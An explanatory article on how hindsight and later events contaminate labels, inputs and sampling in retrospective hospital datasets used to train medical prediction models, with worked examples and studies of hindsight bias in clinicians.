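# Outcome-contaminated labels in retrospective clinical datasets for medical AI

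## How a hospital record is written and turned into training data

Outcome contamination is a flaw in the datasets used to train medical prediction models. It occurs when later events influence a dataset's labels, inputs or choice of time points. A label is the answer a model learns to predict, such as "had sepsis" or "died in hospital", and an input is any information the model receives to predict it. A label is contaminated if it would have been different had its author not known what happened later.

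Ötles, Oh and colleagues pointed out in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) that models that estimate hospital patients' risks have relied almost entirely on past records. Hospital staff write much of any such record when they already know how the patient fared. A model trained on these records can score very well on old cases but be of little use at the bedside, where the later events have not yet happened.

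### One patient's record at four moments

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who comes into hospital with unspecified abdominal pain, which turns out to be caused by appendicitis. The patient develops septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection, and several days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. We can suppose that the patient is a woman who arrives on a Monday morning and dies that Saturday.

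The record begins on Monday at triage, where a member of staff asks the patient some questions, takes her vital signs (such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure) and assigns a level of urgency from 1, the most urgent, to 5. MIMIC's *The triage table* describes this routine at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC, a public research database. She gets a 3, the level its rules give to a stable patient who needs two or more things done, such as blood tests and intravenous fluids. The chief complaint, a line of free text, reads "abdominal pain". A doctor examines her, writes an admission note and orders blood tests and a scan, and the laboratory files its first results in the afternoon. By Monday night the record contains a symptom, some numbers and some orders, and the doctor's note may mention appendicitis as one possibility among several.

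By Wednesday the record is much longer. A radiologist has reported the scan, a surgeon has described the operation that removed the appendix, and the ward doctors have written daily progress notes with their current assessment and plan. The patient is now in intensive care with falling blood pressure. Nurses there chart her vital signs every hour and record each drug as they give it. One of them has taken blood for culture to find out which bacterium is responsible. Someone has added "septic shock" to the problem list, a running list of what is currently wrong with the patient. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that most such entries in Boston's intensive-care units date from the nurses' shift changes, at seven in the morning or seven in the evening. Wednesday's record contains no culture result yet and no mention of a cardiac arrest.

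The hospital records Saturday's death as a discharge. Staff enter the failed resuscitation and the time of death, and a doctor writes the discharge summary. In the Boston hospital, this summary starts with the chief complaint, followed by the history, the course of the stay and the discharge diagnoses, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. The doctor already knows how the illness developed and ended, and so describes Monday's vague pain as the first sign of appendicitis.

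After discharge, coders read the signed notes and translate them into International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, the standard diagnosis codes that US hospitals use for billing. The patient's list now includes appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest. Each code applies to the whole admission, not to a particular day. Billing rules also affect the order of the codes. According to the documentation for MIMIC's diagnosis table, *diagnoses_icd*, sepsis must be listed second, after the infection that caused it. Coders sometimes omit conditions, overstate them, or code a disease that the doctors considered and ruled out, a problem raised in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

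US coders also mark which conditions were present on admission, but this flag doesn't show what her doctors knew on Monday. Under the federal rule that Ramadan and colleagues quote, coders assign the flag after they have assigned the codes, so it is a judgement made in hindsight about which conditions the patient must have had at the start. Her appendicitis would presumably get the flag, although nobody had diagnosed it on Monday. Codes from earlier admissions already existed when she arrived, so if she had diabetes on her list from a stay two years ago, her doctors could have known that from the first hour.

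### Event time and storage time

Most entries in an electronic record have, or should have, two times. The event time is when the recorded event happened, and the storage time is when someone saved the entry. In MIMIC, these are charttime and storetime. Its *Time types* gives the example of a heart rate charted at 04:00 that a nurse validates at 04:40.

A reading in a hospital record can carry a time earlier than when it was entered. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops at 04:00 on Wednesday, and a busy nurse files the reading at 04:40 with its true time of 04:00. A model running on the live system at 04:15 doesn't have the reading, but a researcher who opens the record two years later and selects everything with an event time before 04:15 gets it. Ötles and colleagues call such vital signs "backdated". The nurse is right to record the true time, because the doctors need to see when the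 pressure fell. The researcher's mistake is to treat the time of the event as the time at which the system had the information.

Delays of this size are common. In *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* (2022), Han, Sohn and colleagues timed nurses on the general ward of a Korean cancer hospital. When nurses typed in vital signs by hand, they recorded them an average of 44.7 minutes after measuring them. With devices that sent most readings straight to the record, the average delay was 4.3 minutes. Event times also contain errors, because staff often reconstruct them from memory. In *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering* (2026), Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues put observers in the operating rooms of a children's hospital and compared the observed times of 1,217 events, such as the first incision, with the times in the record. Nurses had entered about half of the events late.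 The recorded time was wrong by more than a minute in 1.3% of entries made at once and 38% of entries made more than 20 minutes late.

Some distortions leave a trace in the record. Albu and colleagues describe a nurse who completes a task at 09:12 and files it at 11:31, while the software enters the time of the task as 08:00, the start of the shift. Because this default falls on the hour, a column full of exact hours is a warning sign. *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* includes an example that leaves no trace. One nurse described in an interview giving extra insulin before the doctor had updated the order, after which "the time on your records looks perfect".

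A laboratory test can have several timestamps: the order, the planned collection, the actual collection, the preliminary result and the final result. A positive blood culture often comes back more than a day after the nurse drew the blood. Albu and colleagues therefore recommend dating a culture by its result time if it is a model input, because a live model could not have had the result sooner. If the culture helps determine the label, such as when an infection began, they recommend using the collection time, because the bacteria were in the blood by then.

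Even when the storage time is correct, the content may not be what staff saw at that moment. Many systems overwrite earlier versions of an entry, so an extracted timestamp may be that of the last change. At the University of Michigan's hospital, Ötles and colleagues found that the flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result, and that the start and end dates of medications changed as doctors revised their plans. Most such changes settle within 30 days of discharge, so a researcher who extracts the record later sees a final version that staff did not have at the time.

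### From the record to a dataset

Engineers copy the record from the hospital's live system into a data warehouse, and researchers then reshape the copy into something a learning program can use. In Michigan, the copying took between a day and a week. To run their model on current patients, Ötles and colleagues had to build a second feed with a delay of under eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift.

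The researcher's first decision is the prediction time: the moment at which the model is meant to give its answer. Only what is known by then may serve as an input. Take a model that estimates, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. For each past admission the researcher sets the prediction time t at admission plus 24 hours and builds a pair (x, y):

- x, the inputs, comes from entries whose storage time is no later than t;
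- y, the label, is 1 if the patient died in hospital after t, and 0 if she left alive.

For the appendicitis patient, t is Tuesday morning. Her x holds her age, the triage data, the first blood results and perhaps the scan report, and her y is 1. The researcher turns x into a fixed-length row of numbers (highest pulse so far, latest white-cell count, whether a scan was ordered) and does the same for many thousands of other admissions. A learning program then fits a function from x to the probability that y is 1, and the researcher tests the function on patients whose rows the program did not use. Many models repeat the prediction every day or hour, in which case one stay yields many rows, each with its own t.

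A label has to come from after the prediction time, or there would be nothing to predict, so a later date alone does not make it contaminated. Contamination can occur in the model's inputs, for instance when the data for a prediction made on Tuesday include a billing code for a cardiac arrest that happened on Saturday. It can also occur in the label itself. Death is an easy label because nobody disputes it, but a person or a rule has to decide whether a patient had sepsis on Wednesday, and a person making that decision can usually see the whole chart, including how the hospital stay ended.

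Much of this work uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). The current generation, MIMIC-IV, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in collaboration with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Version 3.1 covers 364,627 patients from 2008 to 2022, with 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays. Researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement can access the data, and thousands of studies have used some version of it. To protect privacy, the database's makers shift all of a patient's dates by the same random offset, which preserves the intervals between that patient's events.

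Johnson and colleagues removed the audit trails, which log changes to each entry, to simplify the tables. The only free-text notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports, so the doctors' daily progress notes are missing. Blood culture records contain only the final interpretation, although the laboratory usually gives doctors interim results. The diagnosis table gives only the final ICD codes, without timestamps. Its five columns identify the patient, the stay, the rank of the diagnosis, the code and the version of the coding system. The appendicitis patient's row for cardiac arrest therefore looks just like her row for appendicitis, and a researcher cannot tell from the table that on Monday her doctors had made neither diagnosis. Ramadan and colleagues point out that the documentation warns against using a stay's codes to predict the outcome of the same stay, though many published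 models do it.

### How researchers score and test a model

The 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions that Ramadan and colleagues analysed ended in death 2.0% of the time. Apply that rate to 10,000 admissions and there are 200 deaths. Now take an invented model that flags the 1,000 patients with the highest risk scores:

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |
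| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of the patients who died that the model flagged, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Positive predictive value is the share of the flagged patients who died, here 140 of 1,000, or 14%. Both depend on the threshold the researcher sets for a flag. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. It would fall to about 7.5% if only 1% of patients died and the model flagged the same proportions of those who died and those who survived.

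The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The 200 deaths and 9,800 survivors make 1,960,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means that the patient who died has the higher score in 90% of them. A model with a decent AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The Michigan model predicted a bowel infection that 0.7% of patients caught in hospital. In live use, it had an AUROC of 0.767 and a positive predictive value of 2.6%, which means that about 97 of every 100 patients above its threshold did not get the infection.

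Researchers obtain such figures from three kinds of test. In retrospective validation, they test a model on records that were complete before the test began. In a silent trial, they run it on live patients but hide its output from clinicians, as Ötles and colleagues did for 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign which patients' clinicians see the output, then compare how the two groups of patients fare. A silent trial keeps later events out of the inputs because they have not happened when the model runs, but its labels may still come from people who read the chart afterwards.

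## Ways the outcome enters a dataset, and why ordinary testing misses it

Information about later events can enter a dataset in four ways. Someone may label a case already knowing how it turned out. The inputs may include entries that staff wrote after the outcome. A clinician's action, such as starting antibiotics, may both define the label and serve as an input. Or the researcher may choose which part of each record to use by counting back from the outcome. One dataset can have several of these faults, and the usual test on held-out patients doesn't reveal any of them.

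### Labels written with hindsight

Suppose a researcher asks a doctor to read the appendicitis patient's chart and decide whether, on Tuesday morning, she already had sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Tuesday's entries offer little evidence, only abdominal pain and perhaps a slight fever and a raised white-cell count. But the doctor has also read that she went into septic shock on Wednesday and died on Saturday, and may well answer yes. The same doctor might answer no if the same Tuesday entries were in the chart of a patient who went home on Thursday.

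An invented example shows how this can distort a model's score. A researcher has 200 charts, from 100 patients who died and 100 who survived. Half of each group truly had sepsis, so in these charts sepsis has no connection with death. Reviewers who know the outcomes label 80 of the dead and 30 of the survivors as septic:

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly had sepsis | 50 | 50 | 100 |
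| Labelled septic | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Labelled not septic | 20 | 70 | 90 |

A score that only predicts death, giving 1 to every patient who died and 0 to every survivor, carries no information about sepsis. Because the score has only two values, many pairs of positive and negative cases tie, and the AUROC counts each tie as half a correctly ranked pair. The AUROC then equals (1 + a − b) / 2, where a is the share of positive cases that score 1 and b is the share of negative cases that do.

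- Against the reviewers' labels, a is 80/110, or 0.73, and b is 20/90, or 0.22. The AUROC is 0.75.
- Against the truth, a and b are both 0.50. The AUROC is 0.50, which is guessing.

These labels also lower a good model's AUROC. Suppose the reviewers made as few mistakes as these totals allow, labelling 30 patients who died without sepsis as septic and missing sepsis in 20 survivors. A perfect sepsis detector would then output 1 for 80 of the 110 patients labelled septic and for 20 of the other 90, which again gives an AUROC of 0.75. The researcher could not use AUROC on these labels to tell a perfect sepsis detector from a score that ignores sepsis.

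Some later information makes a label more accurate. If a nurse draws blood on Wednesday and the culture grows bacteria on Thursday, that result improves Wednesday's label. A patient's later death is much weaker evidence of sepsis. Sepsis can be fatal, so a reviewer in a real hospital who relies on the death isn't entirely wrong, but the label then partly records whether the patient died, and a model can match it by predicting death.

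People who evaluate diagnostic tests have long called this problem review bias. They compare a new test with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. Review bias occurs when whoever interprets one already knows the result of the other. A pathologist who knows that a scan looked suspicious may call a doubtful biopsy cancer, which makes the scan appear more accurate than it is. In medical AI, the reviewer usually knows the patient's outcome and not the model's output, but the model will also appear more accurate than it is if its output correlates with the outcome.

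The remedy in both fields is to hide the information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work on the third day after major pancreatic surgery. Reviewers see only the observations, drain output and laboratory results available by 06:00 that day, and judge whether the patient has departed from the expected recovery. They review a mix of patients who did and did not develop complications later, without knowing which are which. A patient who departs from the expected recovery but then improves without intervention still counts as a departure, so the label describes the patient's condition that morning rather than how the stay ended.

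### Inputs written after the outcome

Some inputs from after the outcome are easy to spot. Ramadan and colleagues give the extreme example of a code for brain death in a model that predicts death in hospital. Codes that can appear either early or late in a stay are harder to spot.

Take 1,000 invented admissions, of which 100 end in death, and a code for palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and not to cure. The researcher wants to predict death on the first day and uses this code as the only input:

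| | Died (of 100) | Survived (of 900) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the final record | 60 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Code on record on day one | 6 | 3 | 0.53 |

Pairing each of the 100 patients who died with each of the 900 survivors gives 90,000 pairs. With the final codes, only the patient who died has the code in 60 × 891 = 53,460 pairs. Another 36,180 pairs tie because both patients have the code or neither does, and in the remaining 360 only the survivor has it. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 71,550 / 90,000, or 0.795. With the day-one codes, only the patient who died has the code in just 5,382 pairs, and 84,336 pairs tie, so the AUROC falls to 0.528.

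A researcher working from the final table would conclude that a single code predicts death fairly well from the first day. But only 6 of the 100 patients who died had the code on the first day. Another 54 got it later, in many cases presumably because their doctors already expected them to die. The researcher's mistake is to treat an accurate final record as if it described the first day.

### Clinicians' actions in both the label and the inputs

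Some labels come from a rule that may depend on what doctors did. Under Sepsis-3, a widely used consensus definition, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected or proven infection and organ damage, which doctors grade with a points system called SOFA. Records often don't state that doctors suspected an infection, so researchers infer it from the first dose of antibiotics and the first blood culture. If the model also receives that information as an input, it can recover the label from the rule without learning anything else about the disease.

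Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, demonstrated this on the records of 620 surgical intensive-care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They used a statistical model in which each input's contribution can be plotted separately. Without "suspected infection" among the inputs, the model's fit to the sepsis labels was 6%, where 100% is perfect. With it, the fit was 98% and the contributions of all the other inputs, such as white-cell count, dropped to nothing, so the model's output mostly repeated the doctors' own suspicion of infection. Even the SOFA score became redundant, because nearly every patient with a suspected infection in this unit already had enough organ damage to qualify for the sepsis label.

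Diagnostic researchers call it incorporation bias when the test under study forms part of the reference standard, so that the two are bound to agree. This can happen without any action by a clinician. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, describes public datasets in which the answers to a short questionnaire determine the label and also serve as inputs, so a model can do very well by learning to add up the answers. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney-disease models, raises the same concern about studies whose inputs include the laboratory values that define the disease. The review accepts that such models can help distinguish patients who already have the disease from those who don't, but it does not accept them as evidence of early prediction.

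Labels that depend on doctors' actions have a further weakness, because hospitals differ in how readily they order cultures or start antibiotics. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends repeating the analysis with a different label definition, such as one that leaves out antibiotics. If the model then performs much worse, it probably depended on the doctors' habits.

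### Records cut off at the outcome

Outcome-anchored sampling means choosing which stretch of a patient's record to use by counting back from the outcome. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a common form, in which the researcher uses the record from admission to the onset of sepsis for patients who developed it, and the whole stay for everyone else.

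Cutting off septic patients' records at the onset of sepsis makes the two groups' records differ in ways unrelated to infection, even if every entry is correct and has the right time. If sepsis usually begins around day three and the other patients usually stay for a week, a record that reaches day six almost certainly belongs to a patient without sepsis, and the model can do well by counting days. Coming off a ventilator is a similar clue, because it tends to happen shortly before discharge, and the dataset includes that part of the stay only for patients without sepsis. Neither clue works at the bedside, because nobody knows on day three whether the researcher would have cut off the patient's record there.

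The same thing can happen with text. *From Sentiment to Signal*, an article on the emotional tone of intensive-care notes, discusses a design in which researchers label notes written close to discharge as positive and notes written close to death as negative. Notes from a patient's last days often mention comfort care, family meetings and bereavement support. A model can use such phrases to separate the two groups well, but the phrases result from a decision the doctors and family have already made.

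### Why new patients do not expose the fault

The standard safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test set, data the model was not trained on. This catches overfitting, in which a model relies on patterns that occur in the training data only by chance.

The safeguard fails if the same patient appears on both sides of the split. Lasko and colleagues recount that the developers of CheXNet, a well-known model for reading chest X-rays, at first divided their dataset by image and not by patient. A model tested this way could score higher by recognising a particular patient's chest. Dividing the data by patient removes this overlap, but no division removes contaminated labels and inputs, because they are in the records on both sides.

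Suppose the researcher in the palliative-care example trains on 500 of the admissions and holds out the other 500, with 50 deaths in each half. In the held-out half, about 30 of the 50 patients who died have the code, as do 4 or 5 of the 450 survivors. The AUROC is again about 0.80, because the same coders finished both halves after discharge. In the sepsis example, if the same reviewers labelled the test charts, the score that only predicts death would again have an AUROC of about 0.75. Using a hundred times as many charts would reduce the margin of error but would not correct the result.

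Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the liver part of the SOFA score, which depends entirely on the level of bilirubin in the blood, and included bilirubin among its 43 inputs. The network was right 99.7% of the time on the training data and 97% on the test data. A gap this small would normally suggest that a model has learned something general. When they withheld bilirubin at test time, the network predicted zero in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly what it would get by always answering zero.

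Two medical data contests in 2008 showed the same weakness with separate test data. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) explain how they won both. One contest asked teams to find patients with pneumonia, so the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the records. This left patients whose only diagnosis was pneumonia with no diagnosis. A test record with no diagnosis, but marked as concerning a medical condition, was therefore certain to be a pneumonia case. The winners estimated that this trace alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, while the runner-up's entire entry scored 0.83.

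The winning entry scored 0.88, and the team's automated method matched it without being given the trace as an explicit input, apparently because it used the trace in another way. Researchers could therefore benefit from a leak without knowing it existed.

In the other contest, on breast cancer, the patient's identification number helped predict the outcome. Of the patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with less than 2% of the rest, and the pattern held in the test data. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different periods to include more cancers.

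Testing on a later year doesn't necessarily reveal leakage either. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year. The model had scored very well on unseen data from the following year. The critics praised that testing procedure but argued that leakage undermined the result. Data from a later year include new patients, but the same leak remains if staff still fill in the records in the same way.

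Testing at a second hospital can expose some faults that testing at the first misses, but not those the two hospitals share. If the second hospital's coders also finalise their codes after discharge, the palliative-care code will again score about 0.80. If its reviewers also read charts to the end, they will again label too many of the patients who died as septic. These faults can easily recur because hospitals in one country often share billing rules, and researchers everywhere share disease definitions and ways of dividing up records.

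If practices do differ, the model may score worse at the second hospital, but the researcher still has to work out why. Lasko and colleagues list many causes other than contamination, including a different mix of patients, different laboratory methods and different names for the same test. When the first hospital's labels are contaminated, a second hospital with blinded reviewers may even report a lower AUROC because its labels are better.

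The table compares the four routes and patient overlap. It assumes that the second hospital records, labels and samples data the same way as the first.

| Fault | Does a held-out set expose it? | Does a second hospital expose it? | Does using only inputs stored by the prediction time remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label written with hindsight | No | No | No |
| Input written after the outcome | No | No | Yes |
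| Action in both label and inputs | No | No | Only for actions after the prediction time |
| Outcome-anchored sampling | No | No | No |
| Patient overlap | Only if the split is by patient | Usually | No |

### The "no time machine" rule

The formal account of leakage is nevertheless based on filtering by time. Rosset and colleagues place the prediction at time t(x) and the answer at t(x) + Δt. To avoid leakage, they require every value in the inputs x to be one that someone could have observed at t(x), before any later update. They say that meeting this condition guarantees there is no leakage, but that doing so is often hard in databases that staff constantly revise. The pneumonia contest could not have met the condition, because its hospital records had no precise timestamps.

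Three years later, *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defined leakage more broadly, as the introduction of information about the target, the thing to be predicted, "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". The paper writes legit{y} for the set of observations that a model may use to infer the target y, and any input outside that set is a leak. The set never includes y itself, and what else it excludes depends on the model's purpose. If the model predicts the future, the set also excludes anything from after the time of the prediction.

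Their method has two steps. Researchers first tag each observation, as they collect it, with its legitimate uses. They then enforce a "learn-predict separation", so that neither the inputs nor the training examples carry illegitimate information about the cases the model has to predict. The second step extends the idea of leakage from single inputs to whole examples, so it can also cover faults such as patient overlap.

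*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (Davis et al., 2023) argues that clinical models need a more nuanced rule than "no time machine", which is how practitioners often describe not giving a model any information from the future. Davis and colleagues use models from real hospitals to show that leakage can be appropriate in some cases and inappropriate in others. They ask designers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions.

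Taken in their ordinary senses, the three words raise different questions about the appendicitis patient:

- **Cadence** is how often the model predicts. Wednesday's blood pressure is off limits to a model that predicts once, on Tuesday, but not to one that predicts every day and has reached Thursday.
- **Perspective** is the point of view from which a prediction is made. An order for a blood culture may be news to the person who manages the intensive-care beds, but not to the doctor who placed it.
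- **Applicability** is where the prediction is of use. A model meant for patients whom nobody yet suspects of infection cannot depend on culture orders, because those patients have none.

An input can come before the outcome and still be useless. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that predicts death from all the data up to the moment of death. It might learn that patients die soon after someone turns off the ventilator. The model would be accurate by nearly any measure, but staff usually turn off the ventilator because they and the family have already decided to let the patient die.

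Notes cause a similar problem because doctors often write down what they intend to do before they do it. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that filtering notes by timestamp or deleting obvious words does not reliably remove hints of these plans. A note from Monday evening that reads "home tomorrow if stable" passes a timestamp filter, but a model that uses it to predict Tuesday's discharge is largely repeating the doctor's plan.

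The time rule also does little to catch contaminated labels, because filtering by date cannot distinguish a label that records what happened from one that a reviewer adjusted to fit the outcome.

### When a clinician's suspicion is fair information

Some researchers don't regard doctors' own judgements as a contaminant. Lasko and colleagues point out that human experts rely on them all the time. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and a pathologist asks what led to the biopsy. They see no reason why a model shouldn't use such information if it can infer it from its inputs. Discarding the information could also make models less accurate. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as published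 models that used full records.

Much of this information comes from the decision to run a test. As Ghassemi and colleagues note, doctors commonly test for troponin, a protein that the heart releases when it is damaged, only when they think a heart attack is likely. The presence of a result therefore suggests that a doctor suspected a heart attack, whatever the troponin level. A model that learns this pattern at one hospital would probably predict too many heart attacks at another that tests more routinely.

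Yang and colleagues accept a doctor's order as a valid input if it was on record when the model ran. They are concerned about what researchers then claim the model can do. Suppose one of the appendicitis patient's doctors suspects an infection at 10:00 on Wednesday and orders a blood culture. A model that includes the order at 10:30 uses no future information, and it could reasonably help decide which of several patients with suspected infections needs an intensive-care bed. But a good score at 10:30 is not evidence that the model could have warned the doctor at 08:00, before the order existed.

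Deleting the orders from the inputs doesn't fully solve this. A worried doctor may also ask for the patient's blood pressure more often, so the number of readings reflects the suspicion too. For early-warning models, Yang and colleagues propose scoring only predictions made before some visible sign of suspicion, such as the first relevant order or note. Such a sign is an imperfect substitute for the moment of suspicion, since a doctor may have been worried for hours before writing anything down. They therefore recommend repeating the test with other plausible signs.

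The two positions are compatible. A model that helps clinicians after they have begun to investigate can legitimately learn from what they do, provided its users know this and someone has tested it under local ordering habits. If its developers say it detects illness before clinicians do, they need results from the hours before anyone acted.

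## What knowing the outcome does to the people who label charts

Experiments have found that real people make the same kind of error as the invented reviewers in the 200-chart example, but the size of the error varies a great deal. Knowing how a case ended can change what a reviewer believes about it, such as how likely a disease was on the evidence available at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias when people overestimate how predictable the ending was. Knowing the ending can also change how harshly the reviewer judges the staff, which psychologists call outcome bias.

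Knowing the outcome can change what a labeller believes about the case, which directly affects diagnostic labels such as "had sepsis on Tuesday". It can also make the labeller judge the staff more harshly, but this matters only for labels that judge what staff should have seen or done, such as "missed cancer", "preventable death" or the time at which doctors should have started treating sepsis.

### Changed beliefs about the case

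Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words describing a historical event or a psychotherapy case, with four possible endings. One group estimated the chance of each ending from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence stating which ending had happened, and for three of the four that sentence was false.

In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, students who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The ending students read also affected which details they thought mattered. Those who read of a British victory gave more weight to a sentence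 about British officers learning caution after early defeats. A chart reviewer who knows a patient's outcome might likewise give more weight to a slight fever.

Telling reviewers to disregard whatever happened after the prediction time may not remove the bias. Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but knowing it still raised their estimate of its probability by 9.2 points. A later experiment, in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, was more encouraging. Participants first estimated the chance of the actual outcome with hindsight, then again as if they didn't know it. Their average estimate fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. However, asking people the same question twice with different instructions may lead them to think their answer should change, and a chart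 reviewer normally answers only once.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations.

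Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991), an older review of 122 studies, put the overall effect at a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. It estimated that the bias might change the decisions of nobody in some situations and of at most 7–27% of people in others, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Even a few per cent could matter in a dataset, because these errors all lean towards the outcome and so don't cancel out as random errors tend to.

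Arkes and colleagues applied Fischhoff's design to medicine in 1981. They gave 75 physicians the history of a 37-year-old bartender with hot, swollen joints and asked for the probability of each of four diagnoses. One group read only the history. Each of the other four groups first read that a different one of the four diagnoses was correct. Physicians who read that the patient had one of the two least likely diagnoses, hepatitis or arthritis following a streptococcal infection, were two to three times as likely as the history-only group to favour it. Naming either of the two likelier diagnoses had no such effect.

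Of these experiments, this one comes closest to labelling a chart, because the physicians had to decide which disease the findings indicated. An important difference is that the physicians learned a diagnosis, whereas someone labelling sepsis may learn only that the patient died.

Researchers also tested 160 physicians and trainees at four clinicopathological conferences, where a speaker works through a real case before the audience learns the diagnosis. Half the audience estimated the probabilities of possible diagnoses before the announcement and half after it. Less experienced doctors showed hindsight bias in both easy and difficult cases, while more experienced doctors showed it only in the easier ones.

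### Both effects in the same doctors

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) measured both hindsight bias and outcome bias. They sent four short cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, and randomly varied whether each case ended well, ended badly or stopped before the outcome. The doctors estimated how likely a bad outcome had been and judged whether the care was adequate. In the abdominal-pain case, the bad outcome was a perforated appendix.

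| Case | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: outcome unknown | Estimated chance: bad outcome known | Care rated adequate: outcome unknown | Care rated adequate: bad outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 14.9% | 32.4% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 32.1% | 43.5% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 49.2% | 62.2% | 8% | 5% |

The two effects don't always occur together. In the chest-pain case, a bad outcome raised the estimated chance by 13 points but barely changed the rating of the care, probably because the care was poor and few doctors had called it adequate even without knowing the outcome. A good outcome changed the rating more, and 24% of doctors called the same care adequate. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, neither measure changed significantly. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors all recognised the bad outcome as rare, whichever ending they read. Years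 of experience made no difference to the ratings.

The doctors estimated the chance of a bad outcome, which is close to diagnosing the patient but not the same task. A doctor who thinks a perforated appendix was twice as likely after learning the outcome would presumably also be quicker to label the earlier pain as appendicitis.

### Changed verdicts on the staff

Experiments have found large shifts in how doctors rate the same care when they are told of a different outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which a patient was injured under anaesthesia. For each case, they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and they asked 112 anaesthesiologists to rate the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings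 by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The ratings differed significantly in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Knowing the outcome also affects how supervisors rate trainee doctors' reasoning. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 Dutch supervisors read six cases in which a trainee had failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. In one, a trainee treated breathlessness as pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. The supervisors gave the trainee's reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so a dataset that recorded these averages as pass or fail would give opposite labels to the same reasoning.

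The effect can be just as strong when reviewers look for specific faults. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians a list of reasoning errors and asked them to identify any that appeared in eight cases. The physicians found an average of 3.45 errors when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a correct one. They also disagreed about which errors were present, so a detailed checklist doesn't guarantee consistent labels.

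A team can't easily predict from these experiments how much its own labels will shift. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the medical education site St Emlyn's, discusses a 2019 experiment by Banham-Hall and Stevens in which 93 clinicians rated three cases. They rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. Their ratings also fell in a headache case, but not in a chest-pain case. In the Dutch experiment, ratings changed for chest pain but not for headache. The details of a case therefore seem to matter more than the patient's main symptom.

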